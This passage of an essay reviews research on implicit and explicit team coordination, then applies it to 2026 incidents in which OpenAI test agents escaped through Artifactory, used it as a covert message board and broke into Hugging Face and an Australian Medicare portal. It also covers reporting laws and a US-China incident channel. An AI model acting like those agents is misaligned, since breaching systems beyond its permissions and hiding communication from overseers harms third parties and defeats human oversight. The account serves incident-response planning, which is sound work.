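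The three exceptions are two studies of airline crews by Gudela Grote and her co-authors, and Yan Xiao's work on trauma and anaesthesia teams. In all three, researchers watched professionals at work or in a simulator. At most one of the 11 favourable studies observed experienced teams and judged their performance by something other than their communication. A study of 42 Portuguese police tactical teams may qualify, but this is uncertain because the review describes its method as observation in one place and as questionnaires in another.

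The review's discussion cites four studies that found more implicit coordination when the workload was high and two that did not. Two of the four are doubtful, because Grote's effect disappeared when she compared phases within each crew, and the heart surgery teams that monitored one another most in critical episodes also talked slightly more. The discussion also leaves out two experiments that the review describes elsewhere. In the naval training experiment, anticipation did not differ between low and high stress. In Volpe's experiment on cross-training, people sent fewer messages of every kind under a heavy workload, and the cross-trained teams did not shift toward volunteering more information and asking for less.

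On this stricter count, two studies found the shift and at least four did not. Only two studies found that implicit coordination helped performance specifically under a heavy workload, and both had students as participants.

The reviewers could not check whether shared experience explains why the studies disagree, although the theory depends on it, because only four studies reported both how much experience team members had with the task and how long they had worked together. The reviewers counted 13 studies that reported neither.

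### What pooled correlations can tell us

A tally of study results gives a study of five teams the same weight as a study of 60. A meta-analysis combines the sizes of the effects and usually gives larger studies more weight. Zimmermann and her co-authors cite one that found that, across a wide variety of teams, those that communicate more perform better.

That result compares different teams, not the same team at different workloads, so it does not contradict the idea that talking takes time and attention, although it seems to. Suppose one team sends 60 messages an hour when it is quiet and 40 when it is busy, while another always sends 30. The first team talks more overall and may perform better, yet only the first team cuts back under pressure. A correlation between total communication and performance does not show whether teams talk less when they are busy, so it neither supports nor refutes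 that shift.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's 2010 meta-analysis found that team performance is more strongly related to complementary knowledge than to similar knowledge, according to Nawata, Yamaguchi and Aoshima's *Team implicit coordination based on transactive memory systems* (2020). A team has complementary knowledge when its members know different things and each knows who knows what, which psychologists call a transactive memory system. This agrees with Hoeft's finding that overlap between partners' models only weakly predicted who would start to coordinate implicitly. But this relationship does not show that teams use such knowledge instead of asking questions, or that they do so more when they are busy.

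The theory also implies that familiar teams gain less from talking, because their members already know much of what they would tell each other. To test this, researchers would have to compare how strongly talk is related to performance in familiar and unfamiliar teams. Few of the studies in Zimmermann's review recorded enough about experience to allow that comparison.

Nawata and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about people who already work together. They surveyed 1,545 employees in 216 teams at a Japanese construction company, a drinks manufacturer and a logistics firm. Teams that talked more in their daily work also reported more implicit coordination (r = .61). One of the three statements used to measure daily talk was that members "are not afraid to ask others if they do not understand something".

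Among these familiar colleagues, asking freely went together with implicit coordination. The survey covered ordinary days, so people may build knowledge by talking when they have time and then rely on it when they don't. The statistics cannot establish that order, because a model in which implicit coordination leads to daily talk fitted the data about as well. Across 77 construction sites, the company's performance ratings correlated only modestly with implicit coordination (.26) and daily talk (.19).

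### Why a quiet team may not be anticipating

Zimmermann and her co-authors trace part of the disagreement between studies to the way researchers recognise implicit coordination. They make four points.

A team may talk less only because it has less to do. A resuscitation team, for example, stops mentioning the defibrillator once somebody has fetched it. Anyone counting remarks would see a decline, even though the team members were not anticipating each other's needs.

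Implicit coordination can also make messages shorter. "Please get the defibrillator" may become "defi". The team saves time but sends as many messages and makes as many requests as before, so neither the message count nor the anticipation ratio changes.

Third, the reviewers point out that gestures can be explicit and speech can be implicit. Looking at a colleague and pointing to the defibrillator is as clear a request as a spoken one. In a trained team, saying "ventricular fibrillation" can set off a sequence of actions without an instruction.

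Coding schemes do not always separate implicit from explicit coordination clearly. The scheme that David and colleagues used for emergency medical teams counts monitoring colleagues as implicit, but its example of monitoring is "Can we summarise again what we know so far". Another researcher might reasonably count that as a request, and therefore as explicit.

The reviewers suggest that messages that outsiders find ambiguous are a better sign of implicit coordination than silence, because the ambiguity shows that the messages rely on shared knowledge. Researchers can apply this test to both words and gestures, and use it to follow a team as it learns.

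However, the test conflicts with the older definition. If the nurse says "The child weighs eighteen kilos" before the doctor asks, he is coordinating implicitly, as Serfaty, Entin and Volpe defined the term. But any outsider would understand him, so the remark counts as explicit under the ambiguity test.

Zimmermann used these indicators in her experiment on repeated emergencies, in which 35 groups of three medical students each resuscitated two simulated patients. She compared successive defibrillations, which are much alike, so if a group talked less, it was less likely to be because there was less to do.

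With repetition, the groups used fewer words and messages, carried out more steps without speaking, and made remarks that were harder for an outsider to interpret. These changes carried over to the second patient. Messages also became shorter, though not significantly so between one defibrillation and the next with the second patient. The groups continued to communicate more explicitly during steps that required people to focus on the same thing at the same time than during steps they could do in parallel.

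The experiment is good evidence that people who repeat a task together soon need fewer words for it, even without years of shared work. Its hypotheses were about communication, so it does not show that using fewer words helped the patients. It also did not compare different workloads.

### Classifying one team in several ways

Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same team. In this invented example, an emergency team treats one patient in a quiet ten minutes and two in a busy ten minutes. Every request gets one reply, and people speak at 120 words a minute.

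| | Quiet | Busy | What the change suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 | 20 | More explicit |
| Unprompted transfers | 20 | 30 | More implicit |
| Unprompted transfers per patient | 20 | 15 | Less implicit |
| Anticipation ratio | 3.0 | 2.5 | Less implicit |
| Words per message | 9 | 6 | More implicit |
| Minutes of silence | 7.0 | 6.5 | Less implicit |

Researchers could count correctly and still reach opposite conclusions, depending on which measure they used. Those who counted volunteered facts or measured the length of messages would report the predicted shift, while those who used the anticipation ratio or timed the silences would report the opposite.

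Questionnaires add to the confusion. To measure implicit coordination, Nawata and colleagues asked employees whether their team had "good chemistry", could communicate with abbreviated explanations, and implicitly understood what each person should do. Members of the invented team might agree with all three statements, but their answers would be general opinions of the team and could not show whether they coordinated differently when the second patient arrived.

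The problem is worse in *Teams in Transition*, in which Konradt, Schippers and colleagues (2021) followed 175 student teams through a two-month course. They measured implicit coordination with items about helping colleagues and noticing their workload. For explicit coordination, they reversed an existing coordination scale, so that a team scored high if its members agreed that "There was much confusion about how we would accomplish the task" or that they often had to start again.

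The study found that implicit coordination was associated with improving grades and explicit coordination with declining grades. The second result is unsurprising if explicit coordination means confusion. A team that avoided confusion by asking clear questions would score low on this scale, and so would the invented team if it stayed orderly, even though its requests doubled when it was busy.

These differences stem from the definitions. In Zimmermann's review, 15 studies draw on early work by Serfaty, Entin and their colleagues to define implicit coordination. That work emphasised volunteering information. Fourteen studies cite the 2008 theory by Rico and his co-authors, which emphasised adjusting without direct communication. When team members volunteer more information, their coordination becomes more implicit by the first definition but may become less so by the second.

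### Heartbeats, eye movements and the amount of talk

Some researchers hope to avoid interruptions and self-ratings by recording speech, eye movements or bodily signals while a team works. *Review on unobtrusive estimation of team processes underlying team situation awareness* (Zhecheva, Groen and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 such studies published between 2000 and 2025, 19 on shared mental models and 33 on coordination.

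The amount a team talks is a poor guide to how strong its shared mental model is. Three studies found that teams with stronger shared models talked less, but a study of online gaming found that they talked more. In a naval simulation, teams with stronger models made more statements about the task when members were apart than when they were together, and the difference was larger in demanding conditions.

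In one study of an online football game, teams spent less time in silence as their coordination improved, but another study found no link between silence and coordination. The two studies also disagreed about whether people in well-coordinated teams speak over one another more or less.

Studies of how much information team members volunteer and request have had more consistent results. In two naval studies, more experienced teams requested less information, and in one of them they also volunteered more relative to what they requested. Both studies came from the same research group. They also treated experience as a sign of strong shared understanding, so individual skill could also explain the result.

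Signals from the body have similar problems. In one experiment, teams built things together, and researchers later formed sham teams on paper from people who had worked in different teams. Heart rates matched more closely within the sham teams than within the real ones. Doing the same task may make people's heart rates similar, whether or not they are coordinating.

Another group trained a computer model to detect breakdowns in coordination from heart rate and the skin's electrical activity. It detected 96 per cent of the breakdowns that experts had identified, but at most 29 per cent of its alarms were correct. An instructor could use such a model to decide which parts of a recording to review, but a busy team would soon learn to ignore its alarms.

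Zhecheva and colleagues conclude that no single measure captures shared mental models or coordination. The studies they reviewed also differ in what they count as good coordination. Nearly half of the coordination studies compared conditions that required teamwork with conditions that did not, and so treated any team whose members had to work together as well coordinated. Of ten tests of whether shared mental models or coordination were related to performance, five found a positive relationship, two found a negative one and three found no significant relationship.

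They advise researchers to begin with a task analysis, which means working out what the task requires of each person at each stage and then predicting how a particular measure should change. Zimmermann and her co-authors also complain that studies of implicit coordination pay too little attention to the task.

A researcher could follow this advice by listing, before watching a recording, what each person will need and when. The researcher would then note whether a colleague met each need unasked, after a request, too late or not at all. Silence would count in a team's favour only if somebody's need had been met, and help given without speaking would be counted too. The method would work less well in emergencies where nobody can list the needs in advance.

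### Does implicit coordination suit routine work?

Studies might disagree partly because implicit coordination suits routine work, while explicit coordination suits new or complicated work. Rico and his co-authors predict something close to this, since people can anticipate one another only while events still match what they know.

Anaesthesia teams coordinated more implicitly during highly standardised phases. With practice, student teams coordinated more implicitly in routine work, but not during complications. The teams Xiao studied talked mainly when they reached a decision point. Zimmermann and her co-authors summarise a survey of projects that companies carried out for clients. In that survey, implicit coordination was associated with better results, but the association was weaker when projects were both complex and highly modular.

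Other findings do not fit, partly because routine work often requires talk. The airline crews Grote studied relied mostly on explicit communication, even in highly standardised phases. The anaesthesia teams that Burtscher and colleagues filmed exchanged more information once the patient's heart had stopped, although a familiar protocol applied. On a flight deck, the routine consists partly of spoken orders and confirmations, which let each pilot catch the other's mistakes.

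Some familiar actions also require close timing. Zimmermann and her co-authors distinguish "loose" coordination, as when one person prepares the defibrillator while another prepares adrenaline, from "tight" coordination, as when several people lift a patient into bed and must all move at the same moment. The reviewers expect tight tasks to need explicit coordination unless the team is highly expert. A lift is no more novel than preparing adrenaline, so novelty cannot explain why only the lift calls for a spoken count.

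Other results point in the opposite direction. The student anaesthesia teams at first coordinated more implicitly in complications than in routine work. In the Portuguese police teams, implicit coordination was related to better performance through their ability to solve problems creatively, deal with uncertainty and cope with stress. The link was stronger in teams with well-developed mental models. If this result is sound, people who know one another's work well may be able to handle some surprises without much discussion.

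David and colleagues have looked most closely at how good teams combine the two kinds of coordination. They followed nine teams of four students through an eight-week resuscitation course. After training, they compared how the four best and five weakest teams behaved in orderly and disorderly phases.

In orderly phases, the best teams monitored more and gave more unrequested help, which fits the idea that routine suits implicit coordination. But they also assessed information aloud more often than the weakest teams. In disorderly phases, the best teams kept giving instructions and acknowledging messages, as the idea predicts. Among the weakest teams, acknowledgements fell from 17 per cent of behaviour in orderly phases to 3 per cent in disorderly ones, and instructions fell below 5 per cent. Yet the best teams also monitored one another more when coordination became disorderly, even though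 the coding scheme counts monitoring as implicit.

This is only a partial test. The researchers identified disorder by how varied the team's behaviour was, not by whether the patient had done something unexpected, so a team could look disorderly while treating a familiar problem badly. With four teams in one group and five in the other, one unusual team could also change the percentages considerably.

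The findings fit together better if we apply the distinction to each need within a task rather than to the whole task. A colleague can meet a need without being asked when he can tell what it is and a wrong guess will quickly become obvious. People have to speak when the need is hidden, when they must move together, or when the spoken reply is a safety check. On this view, a good team would hand over instruments silently but confirm the dose aloud during the same routine operation, as the mixture of the two in David's best teams suggests.

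This version was fitted to results that were already known, so its match with them is not a fair test. A fair test would give teams a single routine task with both visible and hidden needs, then increase the pace without introducing anything new. If novelty matters, people should ask fewer questions about both kinds of need. If visibility matters, they should ask less about the visible needs but keep asking about the hidden ones.

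## Urgent decisions among AI developers and officials

Suppose an AI developer's security staff discover that a model they were testing has broken into another organisation's computers. Within hours or days, a few people at the company must decide whether to halt the model, whom to warn and how much to tell them. Officials who hear about it must decide whether other systems are in danger, whether to restrict access to the model and whether to alert other governments. Unlike a nurse who can see a doctor reach for a vial, these people cannot see most of the information they need from one another. An official cannot observe, for example, what a model did in a company's test environment last month.

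AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on a computer, produce far more records than people can read, so attention is scarce. In October 2026 OpenAI was using its own models to help search about 50 petabytes of data for signs of misbehaviour, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, and someone at each had to read the notice and judge how serious the incident was.

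Secrecy and legal caution also limit what people say. Describing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers, and a company that reports a break-in may give prosecutors evidence. When OpenAI admitted that an agent had entered an Australian government system, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges, as the Associated Press reported in WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. A company's lawyers therefore have reason to want every fact checked before it is disclosed, even though the people affected would rather hear immediately.

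### Hugging Face: what each group knew

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit security flaws. The agents escaped through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and they had also been using it as a message board to share information with one another. OpenAI set out the sequence in a technical report that August:

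| 2026 | Who knew or told what |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the test and the message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of Artifactory. They shut it down, rebuild it and report a flaw to its developer. |
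| 7 July | The security tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI's responders, who begin stopping the test five and a half hours later. |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two companies find that they are probably investigating the same attack. |
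| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Some OpenAI staff knew about the message board in May and others in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that it existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI says this was because such behaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognising it can take several specialist teams. It is much harder to tell who needs to know about agents leaving one another messages than about an ordinary intrusion.

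The exchange on 17 July shows how much depends on what people think to ask. OpenAI asked whether it was a victim, which would not have prompted Hugging Face to discuss whether OpenAI was the source. Three days later, OpenAI's staff asked about particular credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. It said it had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation, a moment Willison (2026) singles out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face may not have found the address by 17 July, so a broader question might not have helped then. But an earlier answer could have mattered, because on 19 July agents used material left from the first attack to break further into OpenAI's systems.

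Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The company asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains. That period excludes the early warnings and the later contacts with Hugging Face. An independent researcher has since found signs that agents were probing Hugging Face on 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went further than OpenAI had described, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Hindsight may also distort this account, because a list of missed warnings leaves out all the alerts that came to nothing.

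OpenAI has since changed what its staff should do when they are unsure. The most serious alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff had responded at once, they would have been expected to pause the test by 12:33. At 14:43 agents stole access tokens, which they used to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. Staff did not begin stopping the test until 17:37.

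### The Medicare portal: 38 days to reach the Prime Minister's office

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its records for similar incidents. It found that one of its agents, while researching medical spending, had broken into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government said no personal information had been accessed.

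Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal on 18 June (early morning on 19 June in Canberra). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, Canberra time, the company emailed Services Australia's address for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

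About 38 days passed between OpenAI recording the incident and the Prime Minister's office hearing of it. OpenAI accounted for 29 of those days, the unread inbox for one and a half, and Services Australia for most of the rest, so better handling in Canberra could have shortened the delay by nine days at most.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told the parliamentary inquiry that it had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". OpenAI had had an easier opportunity to do so. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, relaying reporting by Guardian Australia, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and that the breach did not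 come up. Altman may not have known about it.

The email also made the problem easy to underestimate. In it, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" to Services Australia and said that one of its models had used it to read internal files and create a small test file. A careful reader could work out that an AI agent had broken into a government server, but the email arrived among tip-offs from the public and described the event as a flaw that needed fixing. Like the Avianca crew who reported low fuel without declaring an emergency, OpenAI reported what had happened without making its significance clear. The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

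Up to 10 September, the messages about the breach included one unprompted transfer of information and no requests. The government made no requests because it did not know about the breach, so the count is not evidence of perfect anticipation, even though it looks like it. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. A government in this position cannot ask for the information it needs, so the developer has to volunteer it.

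The same thing can happen without AI. In September 2025 a fault at the Australian telecom company Optus blocked emergency calls. Optus emailed the Department of Communications at an address that the department had retired a week earlier, and nobody read the message for more than a day (Muzaffar, 2025, *Australia's telecom company sent outage alerts to wrong emails*). Optus had already used the new address for other incidents. Its first email also said that the fault had affected ten calls, when more than 600 had failed. Three people died. Early reports are sometimes badly wrong, so they are of limited use unless corrections follow.

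### Reporting duties as pushes agreed in advance

A reporting law settles some of the questions the Medicare case left open. It specifies which events a company must report, to whom and how soon, so nobody at the company has to guess whether officials would want to know.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours once it takes effect in January 2027. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm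 to health or property, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The table shows when each time limit would have expired if it had started on 12 August. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by that date.

| | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August |
| California's SB 53, no imminent danger | 15 days | 27 August |
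| OpenAI's actual notice to Services Australia | 29 days | 10 September |

These dates show only how quickly the rules require a report. New York's law was not yet in force, and California's mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, whereas Marles described the impact of the Medicare breach as "relatively minor". More importantly, a developer could meet every deadline in California, New York and the EU without telling the Australian government that its agent had entered a government server.

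Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. That model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and developers may use the fewest safeguards when testing such prototypes.

It also matters when the reporting period starts. California counts from the discovery of an incident, and New York from when the developer determines that one has occurred. Under New York's rule, a company that spends four weeks establishing the facts might argue that the period began only at the end of those weeks. A rule would leave less room for delay if the period started with an event that staff can recognise before they understand it, such as a model entering a system it had no permission to use.

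Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this. The Optus case suggests the law should also name an address that someone monitors at all hours and require each side to test it.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House wrote of "SI incidents" (President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence"), while China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents". The difference is probably harmless because both terms refer to the same technology.

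A disagreement about the word "incident" could do more damage. Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP interviewed for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether it would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. If one side expects a call about any agent that strays into its networks and the other plans to call only about disasters, the first could take silence to mean that no agent has strayed when the second means only that there has been no disaster. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still described a direct channel for serious incidents as an aim of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

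The channel would matter most if an agent from one country got into sensitive systems in the other. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the same AFP report, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A phone call alone might not be enough, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The caller would need to offer information the other side could check, such as the agent's network addresses, when the developer would shut it down, and records that matched what the victim could see. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out their connection in a similar way, by comparing credentials and addresses.

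After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting included this. Officials on each side may believe they share an understanding, but no text specifies whether a person must approve each strike or only the general plan. Like some of Hoeft's student pairs, they may be mistaken, and the two militaries might discover the mistake only in a crisis.

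### Which of these groups resemble the teams in the studies

The studies mostly concern small teams with one task, one leader and frequent contact. Some groups that would handle an AI emergency resemble these teams much more than others do. The entries below are judgements based on the 2026 cases and on how such groups usually work.

| | Joint practice | Known roles | Common goals | Feedback | Pace |
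|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's incident team | Frequent, through real alerts | Clear for ordinary intrusions, less so for novel behaviour by models | Mostly | Fast | Minutes to hours |
| One government's crisis cell | Exercises and other emergencies | Set by plans that span several agencies | Mostly | Slower | Hours to days |
| A company and a government | Little | Each may not know whom to contact | In part, but liability and publicity divide them | Rare | Days to weeks |
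| Two rival governments | Very little | Unsettled | Avoiding accidents | Hard to interpret | Possibly hours |

The company's incident team is the group most like the naval and medical teams that have been studied. Its members can practise together, learn one another's jobs and quickly find out whether a fix worked, so the results from those studies may well apply to them. But the people who saw the warnings at OpenAI in May, June and July belonged to several groups, and a team whose members anticipate one another's needs well may still fail to pass information to other teams.

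A government's crisis cell also resembles the teams in the studies once its members have gathered. In the Medicare case, most of the government's delay came before then, while a single agency was checking the report.

Companies and governments differ from the studied teams in a more basic way. Those teams had little time to talk, but OpenAI had 29 days to make a phone call. The company says it held the message back because it was uncertain about the facts, and saving a few seconds of communication would not resolve that uncertainty. The kind of time pressure that researchers study did arise on 19 July, when responders were working out what was happening while agents were breaking into OpenAI's systems, but that was within one company.

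Rival governments have even less in common with the teams in the experiments. Cramton found that people in dispersed teams could not tell what a partner's silence meant, even though they shared a goal. A rival government must also consider that the silence may be deliberate.

### Agreeing beforehand what to send unasked

The strongest case for applying this research to AI emergencies is in planning. Teams that planned well in the Gunship experiment volunteered more information and made fewer errors under a heavy workload, and naval teams improved after a short course in anticipation. The evidence is moderate for single teams but weak for separate organisations, where it consists of cases like Medicare and Optus. The lack of a working arrangement plainly did harm in those cases, but nobody knows how often such arrangements succeed.

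An agreement between a developer and a government could list the events that call for a message, the person who receives it and a deputy, and the few facts the first message must contain. These facts might be what the model did, which system it reached, whether it still has access, and what the company does not yet know. Saying what it does not know lets the company report early without pretending to be certain.

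The list has to be short. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations took up their recipients' time, and a developer loses none of that time when it sends one more. If every company reported every odd action by every agent, officials would soon check urgent notices only once a day, as Services Australia did with its public inbox. Assistants that volunteer information would add to the volume unless someone measured how often people used what the assistants sent.

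### Short updates from leaders

*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates. The naval experiments only weakly support updates from a leader, which went with high scores in one experiment and more errors in another.

In an AI emergency, a first guess can become the official account. If a company's incident leader reports every hour that the agents are "contained", an official who hears this three times may assume that three separate checks have confirmed it. Leaders can reduce this risk by reporting what staff have observed before what staff conclude from it, and by asking each time for any evidence that doesn't fit.

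Organisations have a better reason to send each other updates, which is that early reports are often wrong. If Optus had sent a revised figure as soon as it had one, officials could have stopped relying on its count of ten calls. This reason does not depend on the naval results, because it concerns correcting facts rather than sharing a leader's view of them.

### Saying what one will do next

The fastest teams in the block-delivery experiment sent more messages about upcoming work, but the result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. It therefore only suggests that people should announce their next action, even for the students in the experiment, who were steering robots around a map.

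The Medicare emails do show a need for such announcements. Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would disclose the breach before the government was ready. A sentence such as "We will publish nothing before noon on Thursday, and we will ring you first" would have told them how long they had. An announcement also gives others a chance to object. If OpenAI's responders had told every team in early July that security tests would restart the next day, someone who had seen the message board in May might have asked whether the agents could still use it. This is speculation, but the message would have taken little effort to send.

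Rivals have good reasons to keep some intentions secret. A government that says it is about to cut off a network gives an intruder time to copy what is on it. So rivals may do better to announce only the actions that the other side could mistake for an attack.

### Asking and confirming before novel or irreversible steps

Several kinds of evidence favour going back to questions and confirmations when events are unfamiliar or a mistake would be permanent. The United 232 crew checked even their most basic facts aloud. The medical teams Xiao studied ran into trouble when nobody stated a problem. On the Vincennes, a glance at a display would have shown that the aircraft was not descending, contrary to what was reported. The evidence is moderate because these sources are independent and agree, but no trial has randomly assigned teams to confirm such steps or not.

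A rule of this kind should not slow down steps that people can easily undo, such as pausing a test or taking a portal offline. Suppose an unnecessary pause does one unit of harm and letting a real break-out continue does 100. Pausing then does less harm on average whenever the chance of a real break-out is above one in 100, so the responder should pause before investigating. OpenAI's 30-minute rule follows similar reasoning. Its weakness is that staff may learn to dismiss alarms quickly if false ones are frequent.

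Restarting work deserves more caution than pausing it. In July the security tests resumed a day after OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, before the company's leaders understood what the agents had been doing there. A company could require its security, safety and training teams each to confirm that they know why an incident happened before work restarts. Accusing another government or releasing a model's weights would need at least as much checking, because neither can be undone.

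Closed-loop communication would also have shortened the Medicare delay. If OpenAI had asked for a reply within an hour and phoned when none came, the email would not have sat unread for a day and a half. The sender only has to treat silence as a sign that the message has not arrived, which takes no shared understanding.

### Relationships or formal channels

Some people would prepare for such emergencies mainly by building relationships, through regular meetings, staff exchanges and joint exercises. Some research supports this. London ambulance crews with more exposure to different partners worked faster, especially when busy, and intensive care staff said they needed fewer words with colleagues they knew. People who have met may also be more willing to share an embarrassing fact before they are sure of it. No written procedure can list everything an AI agent might do, so an official will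 sometimes need to call someone who knows the system and will speak frankly.

Others would rely on formal channels, because a company and a government want different things and each can easily misread the other's silence. They can point out that Altman and Marles met nine days before the email, and the government got no warning at that meeting. Familiarity can also make people less willing to ask awkward questions, and a working relationship between two people ends when one of them changes jobs. A written duty still applies to whoever comes next, and a nervous employee can cite it to a manager who would rather wait.

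Formal channels also failed in 2026, since OpenAI did use an official address for reporting flaws. A simple test would have exposed the problems by showing how long a message took to reach someone with authority to act. Between organisations, it therefore seems wiser to start with a formal duty to report and use joint exercises to test whether the route works. The case for practising until people can anticipate one another is stronger inside a company's incident team, where they share an employer and meet the same problems every week.

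A joint exercise could measure this directly. The organisers would score it against a list of participants' needs drawn up beforehand. They would also give only one participant a fact that contradicted the official account and see whether that person spoke up. The Medicare case would score badly because OpenAI was late to tell Services Australia that its server was open to intruders, and the agency was late to tell the Prime Minister's office that an AI agent had broken in. If the same people repeated the exercise with a faster-moving incident, the organisers could see whether participants began to anticipate one another's needs or merely stopped asking.
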